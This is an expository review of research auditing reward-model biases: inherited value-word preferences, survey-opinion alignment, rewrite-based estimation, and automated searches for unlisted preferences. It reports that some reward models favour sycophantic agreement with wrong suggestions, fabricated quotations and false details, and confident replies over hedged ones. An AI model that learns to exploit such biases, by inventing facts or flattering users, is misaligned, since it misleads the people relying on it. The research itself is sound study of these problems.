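The contrast between "love" and "freedom" rested on a few striking words. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast systematically on ten leading reward models built on Gemma and Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question by combining six adjectives (three positive, such as "greatest", and three negative, such as "worst"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word.

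The researchers sorted the answers with two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers the "Big Two" dimensions of human motivation, agency and communion. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The other list, the second Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each reward model and question, the researchers ranked the listed words by score and took the median rank of each category.

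For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. If the models had simply given high scores to familiar words, they would have ranked the same words highly on both kinds of question.

Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that favours a category would beat a random one from the other family about 61% of the time.

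The top ten answers give a more concrete picture:

| Average per reward model | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |

Communion words outnumber agency words in both columns, so "Llama-based models favour agency" means that they favour it more than Gemma-based models do. A Llama-based model should not be expected to put achievement above love.

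Results for the moral categories were less consistent. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a preference for the words themselves, regardless of the question.

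### A reward hidden in two language models

If these preferences come from the base models, they should be visible in Gemma and Llama before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues compared the next-token log-probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

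They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward, by running the exponential formula backwards:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ stands for the starting policy and $\pi_2$ for the trained one. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers. The algebra holds even if $\pi_2$ wasn't trained from $\pi_1$, so an auditor can take Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$ and ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

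Very rare tokens spoil the raw formula. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" with probability 0.5 and Gemma with probability 0.1. The log ratio is $\ln 5$, or 1.6. A scrap of code with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-15}$ has a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q-\ln p)$$

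where $p$ is the probability under $\pi_1$ and $q$ the probability under $\pi_2$. "Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the scrap of code practically nothing.

To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then checked whether eight formulas could recover the ten words by comparing the copy with the original. The weighted score was one of four that ranked all ten at the top, and it also tied for the best result when the chat formatting differed from the training format.

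On the "greatest thing" question, the implicit reward for turning the small Gemma model into the small Llama model was highest for the token "Freedom". It was lowest for a formatting mark and second lowest for "Love". The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap was generally wider for larger models. This part of the evidence comes from a single question, but it shows that the difference was already present in models not yet trained to score replies.

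### The same preference data on different base models

The public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the follow-up also included a controlled experiment. The team trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and preference pairs. For each base model, one run used about 77,000 Skywork pairs, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

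During the Skywork runs, the researchers saved the models every 1,000 steps and scored the vocabulary again on the "greatest thing" question. The gap between the two models was widest at the first check, narrowed over the first four, and stopped closing about a third of the way through training. The Gemma-based model's scores had risen for agency words such as "choice" and fallen for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores had shifted the other way, toward words such as "families". Each model kept some of its original leaning even though both were trained on the same pairs.

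The size of the dataset affected the final gap, but the choice of dataset made little difference. In these experiments, about 100,000 pairs or more appeared necessary to mitigate the gap. The first Skywork reward models were trained on only about 80,000 pairs, so some inheritance from their base models is to be expected.

More data may not always close the gap. In an exploratory test, the team trained a third reward model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another developer's reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

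Since the pairs and settings were the same, the remaining gap must come from the base models. The experiment tracked only agency and communion, so it does not show how many other preferences behave this way.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Opinion surveys also provide short answers, with the advantage that thousands of people have already responded to them. Elle (2025) used them in *Reward Model Perspectives* to study whose opinions reward models favour. The study tested seven open reward models, including Beaver, Starling and UltraRM. None of the seven was among the ten in the token searches.

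The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It records the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Elle gave each reward model each question and its options, followed by one option as the answer, and repeated this for every option.

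The softmax function then turned the scores into percentages by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. These percentages are also how often the ideal policy at $\beta=1$ would pick each option if the starting policy picked every option equally often. Elle compared these percentages with those of each group on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For ordered options, the measure counts a shift from "definitely" to "probably" as smaller than a shift from "definitely" to "definitely not".

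A second dataset, PRISM, contains conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies. Agreement with its respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two models built on Pythia, an open language model. These figures are hard to interpret because the percentages softmax produces depend on the scale of the scores. Four options that score 0, 1, 2 and 3 receive 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. If another reward model gives them scores a tenth as large, they receive 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. The flatter percentages will match a divided public better, even though both models rank the options in the same order.

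Elle puts more weight on the ranking of groups by how closely they match a reward model, and this ranking was fairly consistent across reward models. The average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 between citizens and non-citizens. The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. Part of the consistency could come from softmax again, since flat percentages are closest to those of groups whose members disagree most.

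The paper argues that these rankings matter because reward models with the same preference rankings produce the same trained policy. That holds for best-of-N but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the differences in reward also matters.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups with three types of prompt. One included a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female". Another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third identified the group through a survey question and its answer. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes from 0.064 to 0.148). Most reward models matched the target groups better without steering.

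A later test, *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had more success. It gave six models a profile of an imaginary user and asked which of two replies that user would prefer. Two were Skywork reward models and four were chatbots acting as judges. In the best case, the full profile raised accuracy from 42% to about 75%. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Elle's, because the models were newer and the profiles spelled out the user's values and preferred style, whereas Elle's prompts only named a group and left the reward model to infer the group's opinions.

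### From a favourite word to a warm manner

In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues say that a trained policy will most strongly reflect the top-scoring tokens, and they treat these tokens as evidence of differences in behaviour. They trained reward models but no policies, and Elle trained no policies either. The earlier token study is more cautious and describes how these preferences interact with the pretrained model and the KL penalty during RLHF as unclear.

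The top-scoring answer may not become the policy's most common answer, even for the question that was asked. The small Llama-based reward model gave "Freedom" a score of 3.27 and "Love" 2.67. Suppose a starting policy answers "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%. At $\beta=1$, the ideal policy answers "Freedom" about 31% of the time, so "Love" is still its most common answer.

Drawing conclusions about persona means generalising much further, from one question to conversations about spreadsheets, illness or homework. There is some reason to think word choice could be informative. Social psychologists have linked communion and agency to warmth and competence, the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. Earlier work on letters of recommendation found that writers described women in more communal terms than men, which revealed something about the writers' attitudes. If a base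 model's bias toward communion words is part of a broader tendency, a reward model built on it might also favour friendly replies.

But "love" in these tests is an answer about what is valuable, while warmth is a way of treating the user. A curt reply can name love, and "Freedom, and I hope you get plenty of it" is kind without naming it. *EVALUESTEER* measured both kinds of preference by varying the values in a reply separately from its style. Without a user profile, the six models tended to favour secular and self-expression values, such as quality of life over economic security. They also leaned toward cold, formal replies over warm ones, though not always significantly. A model can therefore favour liberal or humane content without favouring a warm manner.

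Preferences among single words can also fail to carry over to longer text. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used the "greatest thing" question to score single tokens found only in African American Vernacular English or only in Standard American English. Reward models gave the African American Vernacular English tokens higher scores. In full reasoning problems, however, they often reversed this preference and penalised the dialect, by an amount that depended on the task and the model. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning problems changed the dialect of the prompt, while the token test changed the reply.

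The wording of the question can matter just as much. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on pairs of short descriptions of situations, one more pleasant than the other. With a fixed, general question as the prompt, five leading models picked the more pleasant situation 42% to 59% of the time, about what chance would give. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, they picked it 69% to 79% of the time. On a test of everyday morality, a clearer instruction raised one model's score from 39% to 99.6%. The token study's 54 prompts reduce the effect of small changes in phrasing, but they all ask for the best or worst thing in a single word.

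A more direct test would measure how much each of the same reward models favours communion words, then check whether those with the strongest preference also give the highest scores to warm versions of ordinary replies. Ten models from two families would be too few, because if the Gemma-based ones scored higher on both measures, the cause could be any other difference between Gemma and Llama. A policy trained from Gemma might also lean toward communion before any reward training, because the preference is already present in Gemma's log-probabilities.

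## Scoring edited versions of the same reply

Warmth, hedging and flattery are features of full replies, so an audit of persona eventually has to score full replies. Replies differ in many ways, and their scores reflect all of the differences. To estimate how much each feature contributes to the score, auditors can label the features of many natural replies and run a regression, or they can edit one feature of a reply and score both versions.

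### Regression on natural replies

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used regression. The data came from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, which had published 160,800 pairs of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. The researchers scored these with two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model had learned from three other datasets, on tasks such as answering questions and summarising text. The later one had also learned from Anthropic's pairs, so the difference between the two gives an idea of what those pairs taught.

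GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot, labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment and refusal. The researchers then fitted

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is a conversation from pair $i$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if it has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two conversations in a pair share, mainly the prompt, so the regression compares replies to the same prompt and avoids the pooling error described earlier.

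The earlier model scored a harmless conversation 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features, while the later model scored it 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model also rewarded refusals and positive sentiment and penalised anthropomorphism.

These coefficients can mislead when the list of features is incomplete. If polite replies also contain fewer typos and nobody has labelled the typos, the coefficient for politeness will include the effect of both. Adding features creates a different problem, because regression can't separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature when the others explained more than 80% of its variation.

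The labels have problems too. Other language models sometimes labelled the same text differently, and GPT-4 Turbo's errors may be correlated with the reward model's. The later reward model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models also did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models seem to apply similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes differ from the annotators'. A large coefficient for "harmlessness" might partly reflect those shared standards.

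The same study included a small editing test, in which another language model, Mistral 7B, changed the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The later reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features the researchers relabelled afterwards, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but positive tone is the closest the study comes to measuring warmth.

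### ArmoRM's 19 ratings

ArmoRM seems to let auditors avoid labelling, since it already produces 19 named ratings for every reply. Wang and colleagues trained five of them (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) on HelpSteer, NVIDIA's dataset of human ratings. An auditor who wants to know whether a reply scored well because it was wordy could, in principle, read the verbosity rating.

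An independent analysis tested how well each of the 19 ratings predicts which reply people favour. Only one passed on 800 of Anthropic's pairs, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs built from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's follow-up dataset.

The contrast is weaker than those counts suggest. To pass on Anthropic's pairs, a rating had to favour the chosen reply at least 65% of the time. Three ratings that failed managed between 57% and 61%, which is still clearly better than chance over 800 pairs. That bar can't have applied to HelpSteer2, where ratings with accuracies as low as 58% counted as passing. The analysis also uses names such as "engagement" and "depth" that don't appear in the published list of ArmoRM's ratings. Only its results for the five HelpSteer ratings are safe to interpret by name:

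| Rating | Accuracy on Anthropic's pairs | On HelpSteer2 pairs with an overall winner | On HelpSteer2 pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

In the last column, the two replies differ by at least two points on the named quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, and by at most one point on each of the others. The wordier reply has the higher verbosity rating 95% of the time, but the reply people chose has the higher rating in only 39% of Anthropic's pairs. So a rating can measure its trait accurately and still be a poor guide to what people choose.

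HelpSteer2 is a fairly easy test for these five ratings, since ArmoRM learned them from HelpSteer2's predecessor. The figure for complexity also rests on only 35 pairs. Even on pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the more helpful reply scored higher more often on some of the other ratings than on the helpfulness rating, with the best at 72%. Many of the ratings are correlated. Across the Anthropic replies, for example, the rank correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. Scores with different names are not necessarily independent, and natural replies rarely differ in only one quality.

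### Rewriting a reply twice

An auditor can create the missing variation by asking a language model to rewrite a reply with more or less of a trait and "change nothing else". Language models don't reliably follow the second instruction. They also tidy the grammar, correct typos and shift the tone, and a reward model responds to those changes too.

Reber and colleagues designed a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to deal with this. They tested it on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They inserted typos only into reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

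RATE has the language model rewrite the text a second time, to put the vowel back. That version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so comparing them gives the right answer, which is no effect. In symbols, let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of reply $y$ that gives it the trait and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that removes it. The estimated effect for one reply is

$$\delta=\begin{cases} r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the trait}\\[4pt] r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

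The effect of the trait is the average of $\delta$ over many replies. As the researchers added more typos to the vowel reviews, the estimates from natural replies and single rewrites moved further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

The cancellation assumes that the accidental changes are the same whether the rewriter is adding the trait or removing it, and that their effect on the score adds to the trait's own effect. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition, because GPT-4o corrects spelling in both directions. Rewrites that change a persona trait may not meet it, because a language model will probably add words to make a reply warmer and cut them to make it cooler. The second rewrite would then restore the extra length along with the warmth, and a reward model that gives longer replies higher scores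 would appear to reward warmth. Auditors can at least check for this by comparing the lengths of the two versions.

The average can also hide a difference between adding a trait to replies that lack it and removing it from replies that have it. Reber and colleagues found that these two changes can have substantially different effects on the score. A reward model might, for instance, penalise a cold reply to someone in distress but barely raise the score of a recipe made friendlier. The auditor has to decide which effect matters for the question.

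Double rewriting can change how successful a repaired reward model appears. NCSOFT designed one to reduce several biases in the open model FsfairX, including its bias toward length. RATE suggested that the improvement on length was smaller than it appeared from natural replies, and that the new model might have begun to penalise complexity. Even an accurate estimate of a reward model's biases may not predict how a policy trained with it will behave.

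### Comparing reward models with people

An edited pair can reveal that a reward model favours some feature, but people might favour it too, so Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same pairs to human judges. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. All four were trained on the same 2024 version of the Skywork preference data.

The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote the answer twice following the RATE protocol, producing one version with the feature exaggerated and a plainer one without it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions concerned research on language processing. Paid participants from the United States and the United Kingdom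 judged the rest.

Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i,\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|a_i-h_i|$$

In pair $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the reward model favours the exaggerated version and 0 if not, and $h_i$ is 1 if most of the people favour it and 0 if not. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. For example, if the model and the people each favour the longer version in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, their skews are equal and the miscalibration is 100%.

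| Exaggerated feature | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. The reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon, which is closer to their training data than to the preferences of the people in this study. In a sample of that data, when only one reply in a pair used jargon, that reply was chosen 54.4% of the time.

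For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to that of people, but they still disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. That may be due to the people as much as the models. The study's published agreement rates imply that, after removing ties, all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs, less than the 25% expected if each judge chose at random. The majority vote on a single pair is therefore a weak standard for these two features. The overall rates are more reliable because each averages over nearly 90 pairs.

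The researchers also asked three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to judge the pairs. The chatbots chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The chatbots' choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness. Developers increasingly use chatbots to label preference data, so a later reward model could learn to favor sycophantic replies even if no human annotator favored them.

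"Sycophancy" has a mild meaning in this test. The questions express opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top. The edits therefore mix agreement, praise and a friendly tone. Most of the questions have no correct answer, so agreeing with the user rarely means abandoning one.

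### Padding, hedging and suggested answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that do have a correct answer. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one was from Ai2, and one was a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a much older language model. The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and reasoning.

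For verbosity, they measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution to a maths problem above an incorrect one. They compared its accuracy when the correct solution was concise and similar in length to the incorrect one with its accuracy when the correct solution was the padded version, nearly three times as long. For hedging, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". For agreement, they used the suggested-answer test described earlier, counting only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

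| Reward model | Accuracy with concise solution | With padded solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
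| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward length. It could not tell right solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, so its 84% accuracy with padded solutions must come from the padding. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. But the padding may also have introduced errors, in which case lower scores would be fair. The language model that wrote it was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and was told to add explanation and context as well as words.

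For hedging, the researchers set out the order that an ideal reward model would give:

$$r(\text{correct})\ge r(\text{correct, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong})$$

The last step tests whether the reward models prefer a mistake hedged with "I'm not sure" to one stated confidently. All five failed overall. The Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged mistake between 0.7% and 10% of the time, depending on the set of questions. Ai2's model was an exception on the general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged mistake 63% of the time.

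Hedging a correct answer also made it less likely to outscore a blunt wrong one, reducing accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. With the Llama-based Skywork model, hedged correct answers to the maths questions outscored blunt wrong ones only 26.5% of the time.

The reward models mostly penalised hedging whether or not they identified the right answer. The penalty would be reasonable if it applied only when they did. On the academic questions, the larger Qwen-based model preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 99.8% of the cases where it ranked the answers correctly, and in 98.7% of the cases where it did not. A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on questions they got right. The correlation ranged from 0.001 for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for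 the Llama-based Skywork model.

All of the hedging results come from adding one sentence to short factual answers. The penalty is so large and consistent that it probably extends to similar phrases, but the test doesn't measure hedging in medical advice or conversation. "I'm not entirely sure" may be a poor way to open the answer to a sum, but it is often accurate to say that a symptom could have several causes, and a reward model might reward that even if it penalises the first phrase.

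The table gives only half of the result on agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is desirable. Ai2's model agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and the larger Qwen-based model 96%, but Ai2's model was more than twice as likely to accept a wrong one. The DeBERTa model agreed with only 60% of correct suggestions and 63% of wrong ones, so suggestions seem to disrupt its judgement without biasing it toward the user's answer. Agreement also varied by subject, with the Llama-based Skywork model accepting 51% of wrong suggestions on the maths questions and 12% on general knowledge.

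### A preference for one model's style

The same audit looked for a preference that is harder to name. Language models have recognisable ways of writing, and a reward model might favour text that sounds like a particular one. For each of ten language models $m$, Fein and colleagues measured how probable the model found a reply, taking the log-probability per byte of text, $s_m$. Well-written or predictable text is probable under all ten, so they subtracted the median for the other nine:

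$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}(s_p)$$

A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the reply is more typical of model $m$ than of the rest. Across 4,800 replies to real users' prompts, the average correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reply's score, ignoring its sign, was only 0.08 to 0.12, or about 1% of the variation in the ranking. For some pairings of a reward model and a language model, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16%.

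Unlike a preference for hedging or padding, this one could affect many traits at once. If the language model with the favoured style writes in a warm, cautious way, training may make a policy warmer and more cautious, even if the reward model responds to neither trait separately. However, the evidence is correlational, and the replies differed in quality as well as style. The result is also a reason for care in editing studies, because if a language model rewrites only one reply in a pair, that reply acquires more of the rewriter's style. Rewriting twice gives both replies that style.

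### Reconciling the audits

The two editing studies seem to contradict each other on length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured the longer version, while four of the five models in the Fein audit penalised padding. The models' generation explains part of the disagreement. Bharadwaj's models were trained on Skywork's 2024 data, while Fein's Skywork models come from the 2025 release. The Fein audit gave every model the same test, and only the oldest model rewarded padding.

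The tests also lengthened different kinds of reply. GPT-4o was expanding answers to everyday questions, where extra words can add content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on stress hormones. A correct maths solution has much less to gain from extra length. Even the newer reward models in the Fein audit tended to score longer replies higher on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, against 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Most of that correlation may come from differences between prompts. When the researchers scored 64 replies to each of 512 everyday prompts, the average correlation within a prompt was only about 0.10, ignoring sign.

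So the newer models probably don't reward length alone, though they may reward longer replies that add information. To check this directly, one could score both studies' pairs with the two reward models that Skywork built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one from each generation. This would separate the effect of the newer training data from the effect of the test pairs.

The two studies measured different traits related to uncertainty, and their results are compatible. The reward models in one study scored vague answers above specific ones, and those in the other scored blunt answers above hedged ones. Since a vague answer can still sound confident, a reward model with both preferences would favour replies that sound certain but commit to little. No single model was tested for both preferences, so this remains a guess.

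Both papers provide less evidence about flattery than their use of the word "sycophancy" suggests. Open reward models favoured a mildly agreeable manner about as often as people did, but they also accepted between a quarter and two thirds of wrong suggestions on questions they could otherwise answer. These results are compatible, since a reward model can give no extra credit for a pleasant tone and still score a reply higher for agreeing with a user's wrong sum. Tone and agreement may also need different remedies, because the correction that Fein and colleagues developed worked on padding and hedging but not cleanly on agreement. Neither study includes pairs of replies that differ only in added praise, such as "what a brilliant question", with the facts and the degree of agreement unchanged, which an auditor would need to isolate flattery.

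## Automated searches for unlisted preferences

An editing study can test only the traits that somebody has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose the traits as well as edit them into replies. They searched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped RewardBench 2 at the time, and found that on many topics it favours replies with extra spaces between words, a preference few people would think to check for.

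### How the search works

The search looks for traits that the reward model favours and a second judge does not. For a trait $A$, let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be the versions of a reply with and without it. Then

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big],\qquad J(A)=\text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_1$$

with ties counting as half. The trait is a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$. The judge is another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people.

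$R(A)$ is a reward gap measured on counterfactual pairs. An appendix also defines the natural gap, but the researchers didn't use it because rare traits would seldom appear in a sample. Editing lets them test traits that no policy has yet shown, though edited pairs are a less direct guide to training.

The search has four stages:

1. The researchers wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to emotional support, and language models wrote the prompts for each.
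2. Six open chatbots with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that go with high reward. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that highly rewarded answers look bad, which steers it toward features that people might dislike.
3. GPT-5 mini edits each proposed trait into a batch of replies, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
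4. The search keeps the traits that best combine a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and these go back to the third stage.

After five rounds and about 320 traits per topic, the researchers tested the remaining traits on new prompts and with two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. With so many candidates, some would pass by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of traits tested. They then removed duplicates and any traits they didn't consider undesirable themselves. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

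The final test was run on prompts that the search had not used. An effect passed if it held for at least two of the three rewriters, with a corrected p-value below 0.01. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

On requests for TikTok ideas, long paragraphs gained 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini did the editing, but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the two extra rewriters. Four candidates showed no reliable effect on the reward model, and all four had their largest effect with GPT-5 mini. The search had used GPT-5 mini throughout, so it probably picked up some quirks of that model's editing along with the reward model's preferences.

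### Triple spacing and invented detail

The triple-spacing result began with a typo in one sampled reply to a question about politics. The first proposed trait, minor spelling errors, lowered the score by 0.40 points, and a variation with doubled words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91, and the search then narrowed this to triple spaces. On the final test, triple spaces added 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter. The judge preferred the spaced version in only 2% of pairs.

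None of the sampled replies had triple spacing, so ordinary training would have no examples of it to reinforce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may therefore never learn some of the biases they found.

The other case study, which is more relevant to persona, uses questions about plausible events that never happened, such as whether a video game update secretly let people on rival platforms play together. The search found that adding a short, uncited quotation from a named official or organisation to a reply raised its score by 1.1 to 1.3 points. In one pair, the original reply only says that the change can't be verified, while the edited reply also quotes the game's developer as denying it.

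The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested it with a trait they wrote themselves, specific false details about the invented event. These details added 2.52 points, although the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs. Language models already invent details often, so a policy could easily learn to do it more. Together with the hedging penalty in the Fein audit, this preference suggests that training against such a model would make a policy sound more certain than it should. Wang and colleagues speculate that preferences like this one help explain why RLHF can make replies more convincing without making them more accurate.

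### Emoji, exclamation marks and "Hope this helps!"

Before running the search, the researchers checked their method on seven features of format and tone. The table gives the average change in score when a rewriter adds each feature.

| Feature | Broad mix of 512 prompts | 64 how-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
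| Affirmative openings, such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |

Most people would associate emoji, exclamation marks and affirmative openings with a chatbot's cheerful manner, but all three lower the reward on both sets of prompts. If a policy trained against this reward model becomes bubbly, a preference for these features can't be the reason. This counts against any simple claim that reward models score warmth highly.

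The search did find one friendly phrase that raises reward. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" added about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, despite the exclamation mark. The judge's preference was exactly even, so the phrase did not count as a bias. The difference could come from the topic or from the phrase, because nobody tested exclamation marks separately on the Python prompts.

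These features are also only surface markers of warmth. A reply to someone whose father has just died can be very warm without an emoji, and adding one might make it worse. The experiment did not measure whether the reward model favours expressions of concern, such as acknowledging that a user is under stress.

### Why one overall score is unsafe

Lists raise the reward model's score by an average of 0.02 points on the broad prompts, but by 2.30 points on how-to questions. An auditor who measured only the broad average would wrongly conclude that this reward model has no effect on how often a policy writes lists.

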